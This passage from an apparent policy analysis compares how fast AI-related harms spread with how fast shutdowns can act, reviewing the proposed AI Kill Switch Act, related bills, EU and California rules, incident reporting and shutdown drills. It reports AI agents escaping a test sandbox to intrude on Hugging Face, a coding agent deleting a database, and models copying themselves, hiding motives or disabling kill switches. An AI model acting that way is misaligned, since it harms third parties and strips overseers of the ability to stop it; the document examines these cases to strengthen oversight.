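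It also does not measure how quickly OpenAI would stop a deployed model. OpenAI monitored its products better than it monitored these tests, so it might detect a problem faster. But it might take longer to decide to withdraw a product, because that would affect millions of people.

OpenAI's production safeguards also protect people only from models that OpenAI runs. The company expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the safeguards out.

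## Which shutdown deadlines would change the outcome

A shutdown deadline changes the outcome only if someone can meet it and much of the harm would otherwise happen after it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule could have protected its stored secrets in July, but it would have been too late to save PocketOS's database, which a coding agent deleted in nine seconds.

### Harm speeds and stopping times

The table combines the timings from the best-documented cases. The "achievable" column shows what a prepared organisation has managed or could plausibly manage.

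| Harm | Time to most of the harm | Achievable shutdown latency | Stopping saves little after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single irreversible act | Seconds | Minutes, if a person has to respond | The act itself |
| Fast self-copying software | 10 minutes (Slammer) to about 4 hours (ChainDrop) | About 1 hour to the first removal, over 8 hours to the last | 10 minutes to about 4 hours |
| Intrusion by agents | About 44 hours (Hugging Face) | About 6 hours from an alert | About 44 hours |
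| Steady misuse of a hosted model | Never levels off | 12 to 95 minutes for an obvious fault, plus decision time | No limit |
| Posted content | Half the direct responses within 24 minutes (Twitter) to 20 hours (Instagram) | About a day from a notice | About a month |
| Released weights | First full copies within minutes or hours | About a day to delist; private copies stay out of reach | About 1 hour for a recall, weeks for casual use |

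A quick response can stop misuse of a hosted model, or an intrusion as slow as the one at Hugging Face, in time to prevent most of the harm. It can prevent some of the spread of posted content. It usually comes too late for single harmful acts, fast worms and released weights.

### Six deadlines compared

The next table shows how much harm each deadline would prevent if it covered the whole shutdown latency. This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that someone detects the harm in time. Each row has its own measure of harm, so the percentages can be compared within a row but not between rows.

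| Harm | 1 second | 1 minute | 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of a database by one command | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| ChainDrop: infected packages avoided | Over 97% | Over 97% | Over 97% | About 45% | Very little | Very little |
| Hugging Face: what was still preventable | Sharing of credentials | Sharing of credentials | Commands on its servers | Commands on its servers | Theft of source code | Nothing |
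| Steady misuse: harmful outputs avoided | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 90% | 70% |
| Posted content: harmful posts avoided | 75% | 70% | 52% | 45% | 29% | 24% |
| Released weights: chance of deleting every copy | Over 99% | 96% | 28% | 2% | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |

The misuse row compares each deadline with a fault that runs for ten days, about as long as the surge in Grok's image edits lasted before X first restricted it. The content row uses the fitted curve for #climatescam and assumes that the platform removes every harmful post at the deadline. The weights row uses GPT-OSS 120B's download rate and assumes that one download in ten leaves a lasting copy and that 99 per cent of holders agree to delete theirs.

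A one-second deadline is stricter than any of these harms requires. A one-minute deadline works almost as well in every row, and both are too short for a reviewer to judge a post.

A one-minute limit makes sense for harms faster than most of those in the table. At its initial pace, Slammer would have grown from one machine to only about 130 in a minute. An agent that deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds would have left about 20,000 of them if it had been stopped after a minute. Only an automatic rule can act that quickly, so a legal duty to stop within a minute would in effect require automation.

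Thirty minutes is about the shortest deadline people can meet, and only if the fault is obvious and staff are on call. That deadline would have made a large difference against ChainDrop, because the worm's big burst came about an hour after the first infected package. At Hugging Face, a 90-minute deadline would have worked almost as well as a 30-minute one, because the agents took more than 11 hours to run their first command on a server. Under either deadline, responders would also have had to cancel the stolen credentials.

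For steady misuse, a deadline is too strict when the needless stops it causes cost more than the harm it prevents. If a fault produces 10 harmful outputs a minute, each doing $100 of damage, tightening the deadline from 90 minutes to 30 prevents 600 harmful outputs, or $60,000 of damage. At $1 million per needless stop, the tighter deadline is worthwhile only if it causes less than one extra needless stop for every 17 real faults. If each output instead injures someone and does $10,000 of damage, the tighter deadline is worthwhile even with five extra needless stops per real fault.

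A 24-hour limit is too late to stop a fast worm or recall a model's weights, but it would still have protected Hugging Face's source code. A 72-hour limit would have expired after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. It would still help with a fault that would otherwise run for weeks, and delisting a model after 72 hours comes before most of its first month's downloads.

### When the clock starts at the order

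Most real deadlines start with an order or a notice, so they cover execution and propagation but not detection. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 took 4 hours 38 minutes from the written directive. The table shows how much harm a 30-minute limit on execution and propagation would prevent for different detection times, leaving out decision time. The doubling harm is the earlier worked example, in which the number of infected machines starts at 100 and doubles every 37 minutes among 360,000 targets.

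| Detection time | Steady harm avoided | Doubling harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 89% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 73% | 99% |
| 6 hours | 39% | 70% |
| 12 hours | 25% | 0.3% |
| 1 day | 14% | Nearly 0 |
| 5 days | 3% | Nearly 0 |

The execution deadline gradually becomes less useful as detection gets slower if harm accumulates at a steady rate. If harm keeps doubling, the deadline stays useful for hours, then loses nearly all its value between the sixth hour and the twelfth, when the worm runs out of targets. For misuse that takes five days to detect, lawmakers would limit harm far more by shortening detection than by tightening the execution deadline. Halving the detection time would avoid 48 per cent of the harm, even if the withdrawal still took 4 hours 38 minutes.

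### Changing the assumptions

Whether a shutdown deadline succeeds against self-copying software depends on the software's doubling time, which is often uncertain by a factor of two or more. The next table uses the same worked example to show the doubling times at which each deadline succeeds or fails. Deadlines are counted from the start of the outbreak.

| Deadline | Prevents over 90% if doubling takes longer than | Prevents under 10% if doubling takes less than |
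|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.12 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 1 minute | 7 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 30 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 90 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 24 hours | 2 h 47 min | 1 h 36 min |
| 72 hours | 8 h 20 min | 4 h 48 min |

There is strong evidence that a 24-hour shutdown deadline would be too slow for fast worms. Such a deadline starts to help only when a worm takes about 96 minutes to double, and published doubling times for Code Red range from 23 to 37 minutes. The second wave of Shai-Hulud doubled every seven and a half hours on average, so a shutdown within 24 hours could have prevented most of it if it grew at a steady rate.

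The case for a 30-minute deadline is weaker. That deadline would work at ChainDrop's five-minute doubling time but not at two minutes. It also depends on how many machines are infected at the start. With 10,000 instead of 100, a 30-minute shutdown would prevent 90 per cent of the harm only if doubling took more than about 15 minutes.

Whether a shutdown deadline would contain an intrusion depends on how fast the intruder moves. A 30-minute deadline would often come just too late to confine the average criminal intruder CrowdStrike tracks to one machine, and even a one-minute deadline would be too late for the fastest.

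The pessimism about recalling weights depends on a guess about how many downloads leave a copy. If only one in 1,000 does, and 99 per cent of holders comply, a recall after 24 hours has about a 55 per cent chance of reaching every copy. If 90 per cent comply, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent, so a recall after a day will probably fail unless nearly every holder complies.

### Limits before the act or before release

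No change in these assumptions would let a shutdown prevent the loss in the first row of the table. A database owner can prevent it only with a limit in place before the agent acts, such as Railway's 48-hour hold on deletions or a cap on payments.

Released weights call for the same approach. Before release, the developer can spend a week on further tests without interrupting anyone's work.

Some American proposals would let officials intervene at this stage. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Blocking an open-weight model could prevent harm that no later shutdown order could stop. But officials would have to judge the model before many people had used it, when they would have the least evidence.

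### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American shutdown bill is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the US House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) connects the bill with the Hugging Face intrusion. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

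The bill would apply to companies that offer AI systems through an API or a hosted service and earn at least $500 million a year from them. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend a single account and shut the system down. A company that only publishes model weights would probably fall outside the bill, though the Department of Homeland Security would review the definitions every year.

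The department could order a stop once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

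At 10 harmful outputs a minute and $100 of damage each, steady misuse would take 69 days to reach the $100 million damage threshold. Knight Capital's trading losses would have passed it in about ten minutes, but the department must still consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before it gives an order. The loss-of-control trigger requires no minimum damage, so it could apply much earlier.

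All four triggers exclude red-teaming and "other structured testing". TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that the Hugging Face intrusion might not qualify, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs, so a court could decide that the intrusion took place outside the test. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and an emergency would be a bad time to settle the question.

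The bill sets no deadline in minutes or hours for the shutdown itself. Once a company receives an order, it must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users and confirm that it has complied, all "as soon as practicable". It has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile, so the company could not delay the shutdown just by appealing.

A company that ignored an order could be fined $20 million a day. The fine would give it a strong reason to comply eventually, but because the fine is charged by the day, the company would apparently pay no more for stopping after 20 hours than after two. A daily fine is far too coarse for a worm that doubles every few minutes. Officials would also have to hold a hearing before imposing the fine.

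### Arguments over the bill

Rep. Ted Lieu argues that the Fable 5 order proves the need for a proper procedure. The government used a trade rule with no risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His complaint about scope is fair, since the order targeted foreign nationals but also cut off Americans. The bill asks the department to consider slower and narrower measures, such as limiting a model's speed or switching off one of its abilities. Lieu's office describes this as matching the response to the severity of the incident.

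But Fable 5 fits his argument poorly. The bill would require companies to have tools for responding to a "credible risk", but the department could use its emergency power to order a stop only after an incident had occurred. Anthropic had seen no harmful result from the jailbreak, so the department might not have been able to act in June.

Critics doubt that a switch would work when it mattered. DW notes that the government would still need private companies to cooperate. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that capable models can copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch, and reports that researchers have caught models trying all three.

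Two of these tactics, sabotage and concealment, count as incidents under the bill, so either could trigger an order to stop the model. But officials can't order a stop for concealment that nobody has noticed, which weakens the bill. A switch that the model's host controls from outside would be harder for the model to disable, but it would not stop a copy on someone else's machine.

### The Emergency Button bills

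Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler AI Emergency Button Act in September. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that it would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and leave the decision to use it to the company. Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

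Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology first. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy replied that another study could delay action further. Paul's example shows a difficulty with a broad mandate, because a sudden stop can also harm patients. Requiring the ability to switch to a backup would solve much of this problem, and the House bill lists that ability among the measures for the department to consider.

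Letting the company decide avoids the hours officials might spend gathering evidence and consulting one another. It would not have shortened OpenAI's delay in June and July, because OpenAI could already stop its own tests.

Thomas Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. No early vote was expected on any of these proposals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that senators of both parties expected no movement, even though the heads of leading AI companies were asking for regulation. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment".

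Another US House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create federal oversight of the most advanced models. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes its main parts as transparency rules, independent audits, incident reporting, an emergency power and limits on state law. Unlike an emergency power alone, audits could find a missing or broken shutdown procedure before an incident.

### California, Europe and Britain

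California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered work on AI safety rules in September, and his administration published its recommendations on 18 November. The recommendations would give the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment, and companies would need verified plans for containing risks. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

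A requirement to act "immediately" sets no measurable deadline. The Fable 5 directive also took effect immediately, but access ended more than four and a half hours later. California's testing proposal may matter more for harm from single acts and released weights, because testers could find a problem while the harm can still be prevented.

The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring or critical infrastructure, be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act doesn't specify how many hours either kind of stop may take.

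| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Event that starts the stop | Time limit | Drills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | Homeland Security's order | None | None |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Loss of control | The company's decision | None announced | None announced |
| California's recommendations | An emergency | The state's order | "Immediate" | None announced |
| AI Act, stop function | The overseer sees a need | The overseer's action | None | None |
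| AI Act, general-purpose models | A breach or serious systemic risk | The Commission's request | None fixed | None |

The Act gives companies at most fifteen working days to comply with a national authority's order, which is too slow for every harm in the table except long-running misuse. Even in that case, 10 harmful outputs a minute would add up to about 302,000 over three weeks. Authorities can set a shorter period, and would have to do so for anything urgent.

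Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports that the UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The argument in its title is that superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. This is a strong objection to a national switch against self-copying systems or foreign weights, because British officials can't switch off servers in another country. It is weaker for ordinary misuse, because Britain could still require a foreign company to close accounts or block a harmful feature for British users. That would reduce the harm to them even if the model kept running elsewhere.

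### Reporting an incident in time to help

Companies already have deadlines for reporting incidents, which are easily mistaken for shutdown deadlines. A report can warn others and lead to a shutdown order, but it doesn't stop anything by itself.

| Rule | Clock starts when the company | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
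| New York's RAISE Act | Determines that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days, 10 if someone has died, 2 if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Becomes aware of a covered incident | 15 days |

Under a 72-hour deadline, a report of OpenAI's 27 June alarm would have reached officials by 30 June, eleven days before Hugging Face's server first disclosed data. Under a 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived on 12 July, a day after the first disclosure.

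The comparison assumes the company had to report the alarm, which is doubtful because the agents had not yet harmed another company. A shorter reporting deadline helps little if the company does not recognise that it has an incident. To catch cases like this, a rule would have to cover near misses, such as an agent that escapes its sandbox without doing damage. Officials would then receive many more reports and need enough staff to read them.

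Even the 15-day reports could prompt a useful order against misuse that lasts weeks, but with a fast worm they help only the investigation afterwards. To prevent harm from a fast worm, officials need a direct line to the companies that can block it, and those companies need permission to act before anyone has written a report.

### Shutdown drills

A company can have a working shutdown switch and still fail to use it in time. A drill could have revealed that Google's red button was slow to start, that OpenAI relied on a control plane that could be overloaded, or that Knight Capital lacked guidance on when to disconnect.

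None of the laws in these tables requires companies to test their shutdown switch. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down, but officials would check compliance after an order. By then, a failure would already have done its damage. The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. A company that never tests its switch might first discover the defect in an emergency.

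A drill has to begin with a harmless planted fault that the staff on duty do not expect if it is to measure the whole shutdown latency. For example, a hosting company could have one test account produce marked outputs that its monitors should catch. The clock runs until staff notice the outputs, get a shutdown order from someone with authority, and confirm that the last server has stopped answering the test account. If the drill began with the order, a company could pass every time and still take days to notice real harm.

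Drills should also cover different conditions, because a shutdown that works on a weekday afternoon may fail on a Saturday night or while the main control system is overloaded. Cloud partners that run the model should take part too.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a company can reliably meet its shutdown deadline. If it succeeds in four drills out of four, its true failure rate could still be as high as 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 12 straight successes the upper limit is 22 per cent, and it takes 59 to lower it to 5 per cent. No company will withdraw its main model 59 times for practice, but it can rehearse every week on a test account or a small share of its servers, and run a full-scale drill once or twice a year.
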